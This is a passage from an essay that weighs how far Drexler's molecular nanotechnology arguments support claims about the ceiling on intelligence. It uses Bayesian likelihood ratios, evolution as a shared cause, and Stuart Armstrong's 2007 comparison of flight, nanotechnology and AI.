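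The first row favours nanotechnology. Even *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the sceptical 2023 review that judged the research nearly dead, calls Drexler's thesis "an impressive first theoretical pass". Critics can recalculate the stiffness of an arm or the heat from a bearing. This advantage is limited because the results depend on the formulas modellers use for the forces between atoms. A commenter under *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?* complained that one can get almost any result by choosing those formulas. Modellers usually adjust them to match measured materials, but there is no molecular gear to measure.

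AI research has nothing similar. AIXI is defined precisely enough to analyse, but nobody could build it. Engineers produced today's leading models by training them on data, and nobody can work out a model's best possible performance by examining its parts.

Intelligence has no agreed unit comparable to the number of atoms an arm places per second, and this causes trouble even in casual discussion. When one commenter under the 2007 essay wrote that current methods were not approaching "proper intelligence", another asked "What's your measuring stick here?" and proposed his own. He imagined a few engineers spending about a month teaching a shared system to make grilled cheese sandwiches, after which robots everywhere could make them slightly better than the average person. If the system could learn almost any manual task this way, he thought it might deserve to be called generally intelligent.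 He said it still couldn't teach second-grade mathematics, because nobody could simulate a child's questions and expressions well enough.

How much these differences matter depends on the conclusion. The permission claim needs neither a design nor a unit, and the brain supports it directly. The headroom claim is harder to support, because nanotechnology's gap depends on having a design and a unit, and intelligence as a whole has neither. In Bartha's terms, this difference breaks the connection.

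The difference in research matters most for the attainment claim, where it weakens the argument that predictions of superhuman AI will fail because Drexler's prediction of assemblers within 30 years did. Nanotechnology had little funding, and its experimenters spent months repairing microscope tips. AI researchers have had neither problem. Drexler's failed prediction is a reason to distrust dates from enthusiasts, but not much of a reason to expect AI progress to be slow.

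*The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, describes how analogies weaken as the things compared become less alike. Someone who has watched many people sleep can predict that the next person will sleep for about eight hours, but they should be less confident about a cat and much less confident about anything less similar. Two laboratory methods for placing atoms are about as similar as two people, but a method for placing atoms differs from a method for thinking a good deal more than a person differs from a cat.

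### A counterexample to "not built, therefore impossible"

The Stanford encyclopedia distinguishes between using an analogy to show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously and using it to make the idea more probable. The nanotechnology analogy is much better suited to the first use.

One counterexample is enough to refute the rule "if nobody has built it, it is impossible". CBN's carbon placement is a counterexample, because it was the first of its kind and the rule would have wrongly implied that it was impossible. The nanofactory is not yet one, because nobody has shown beyond doubt that it would work. The Wright Flyer had already refuted the rule in 1903, however, and no argument about AI requires a second counterexample.

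Few serious critics of either technology hold such a crude rule. Another reader of the 2007 essay searched Google for "nanotech is pseudoscience", found nothing, and worried that Yudkowsky was attacking an imaginary opponent. But a different commenter did call Drexler's arguments "pseudoscientific speculation", though he allowed that they might be "scientific speculation". Moriarty's position was more typical of experts. In a debate filmed in 2005, which IEEE Spectrum quotes, he complained that nobody had managed the most basic step, removing a hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. He wanted to see this done in an experiment and did not claim it was impossible.

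A single counterexample also doesn't refute a probabilistic rule, such as "If many capable people have tried hard for decades and failed, it is probably impossible." That rule can hold despite many exceptions, so arguing against it requires knowing how often such efforts eventually succeed.

### What the gap does to the odds

The facts about nanotechnology support the headroom claim only if they are more likely when intelligence has a high ceiling than when it has a low one. A high ceiling is far above the best human ability, and a low one is only slightly above it. The evidence E is that physics permits molecular machines far better than any that people have built. If someone starts by giving each ceiling an even chance, Bayes' theorem shows how much E should change those probabilities.

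Whether E is true depends on such things as the strength of carbon bonds and the heat that moving parts give off. These would be the same whether intelligence had a high ceiling or a low one. There might be a weak connection, if physical law tends to leave room for improvement in everything. As an illustration, give E a probability of 0.80 if the ceiling is high and 0.75 if it is low. Then

P(high given E) = (0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.516.

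Accepting everything in *Nanosystems* would raise the chance of a high ceiling from 50 per cent to just under 52 per cent.

What matters is the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.80 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.07. Other ratios give these results:

| How many times likelier E is under a high ceiling | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 1.07 | 52% | 21% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
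| 10 | 91% | 71% |

None of these numbers is a measurement. Anyone who thinks nanotechnology is strong evidence for the headroom claim needs a reason to think the ratio is closer to 10 than to 1. The size of the gap is not such a reason. Drexler's arms would be about a billion times faster than CBN's microscope, but a gap of a billion is no more informative than a gap of a thousand if each gap is as likely under one ceiling as under the other.

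Several weak analogies can add up. Ten independent technologies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.07, would have a combined ratio of 1.07¹⁰, or about 1.97, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 66 per cent. But the examples are not independent if they all reflect the same general fact about physics. A fair list would also include technologies already close to their limits, which lower the estimate.

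It is hard to say how much the analogy should change the views of someone who already knew about Drexler's work, because Bayes' theorem describes how to respond to new evidence and an analogy usually rearranges facts that people already have. One solution the encyclopedia describes is to use analogies only when deciding how seriously to take a new hypothesis before testing it. Someone who had never considered that intelligence might have a high ceiling might then reasonably give the idea some weight after reading about nanotechnology, but someone who has already thought about both gains little from comparing them.

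### A shared cause in evolution

The best reply is that the two cases have a common cause. Evolution produced both the ribosome and the brain, and its limitations affect everything it produces. This is the kind of connection Hesse wanted. In an essay from June 2008, Yudkowsky described natural selection as an accidental process that "basically just started happening one day". He wrote that it takes hundreds of generations to do anything, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent elements in an afternoon. If these limitations left cells performing far below what physics permits, they probably did the same to minds.

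This reply shifts the discussion to the gap between organisms and physical limits. Freitas, for example, calculated that an artificial blood cell could carry 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural ones. The billionfold difference between CBN's microscope and Drexler's arms has nothing to do with evolution, because people designed both.

The reply does make the evidence stronger. Suppose there is an even chance that evolution usually leaves large shortfalls. If it does, give a high ceiling on intelligence a 70 per cent chance, and if it doesn't, 30 per cent. That makes the overall chance 50 per cent, as before. Now suppose that a large shortfall in blood cells has a probability of 0.9 if evolution usually leaves large ones, and 0.5 if it doesn't. The chance that evolution usually leaves large shortfalls then rises to

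(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64,

and the chance of a high ceiling becomes

0.64 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.3 ≈ 0.56.

This is an increase of six percentage points rather than less than two. On these figures, evidence about cells could never raise the chance above 70 per cent, because even if we were certain about evolution, we would still be uncertain about the ceiling on intelligence. Evolution's limits are a reason to think brains could be better, but on some tasks there may be little room for any mind to improve.

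The reply also makes nanotechnology less important to the argument. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about Aristotle's analysis of arguments from example, in which people reason from one case to a general rule and then from the rule to a new case. Once they have independent support for the rule, they no longer need the first case. Much of the support for a rule about evolution comes from cases like the giraffe's nerve and the vertebrate eye, which have no connection with molecular manufacturing. The brain's slow signals and the size of the birth canal are more direct evidence because they concern intelligence itself.

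### Flight in 1900 and flight in 1200

The commenter who wrote about "proper intelligence" was Stuart, probably the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. He had compared nanotechnology and AI with earlier technologies, using three tests. His answers in 2007 were:

| Case | Does something like it exist? | Do people understand that thing? | Could existing technology get there without new concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
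| Space flight in 1950 | No | Does not apply | Yes, with rockets |
| Flight in 1900 | Yes, birds | Yes | Yes |
| Flight in 1200 | Yes, birds | No | No |
| Nanotechnology in 2007 | Yes, enzymes | Partly | Probably |
| AI in 2007 | Yes, intelligence | No | No |

This analogy is better than a count of similarities because each test concerns something that could plausibly help or hinder engineers. He concluded that something like nanotechnology would come in the foreseeable future, though certainly not exactly as Drexler described.

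Powered flight came three years after 1900 and 703 years after 1200. Stuart's comparison isn't a forecast with dates, but the order it implied, nanotechnology before AI, has turned out wrong. Nineteen years after the comparison, the best carbon patterns have 18 atoms, while AI does better than expert mathematicians at many open problems.

Stuart revised his view of AI twice, and developments in nanotechnology played no part in either revision. When someone asked whether he still agreed with "Stuart_2007", he said he agreed less. His personal opinion had hardly changed, but he had given some weight to the views of people who disagreed. When someone later asked the same about "Stuart_2012", apparently in 2020, he answered "Nope!" and gave his own research as the reason.

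His tests were also less decisive than they looked. Space flight succeeded despite failing the first, since no animal flies in space. AI has succeeded at a good deal without passing the second, since engineers train models that solve previously unsolved problems but only partly understand how the models do it. Succeeding without that understanding may be harder in nanotechnology. A training program can adjust billions of numbers automatically until a model works, but CBN's chemists have to design and make a new molecule each time they want to change a tool.

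Yudkowsky noted in 2007 that the objection "nobody has ever seen such a thing" could be used against both AI and nanotechnology. It is now much weaker against AI. AI's results in mathematics are a better recent example than anything in *Nanosystems* of a machine doing what earlier machines could not.

The argument from AI to nanotechnology is no stronger. AI's success at open problems in mathematics is about equally likely whether or not there are enough reliable reactions to build a nanofactory, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether one is possible. AI could still affect nanotechnology by doing some of the research, but people can study that causal connection without the analogy. Drexler's calculations give a figure for how much better than today's machines the molecular machines that physical law permits could be, but AI's success has not provided a comparable figure for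 intelligence.
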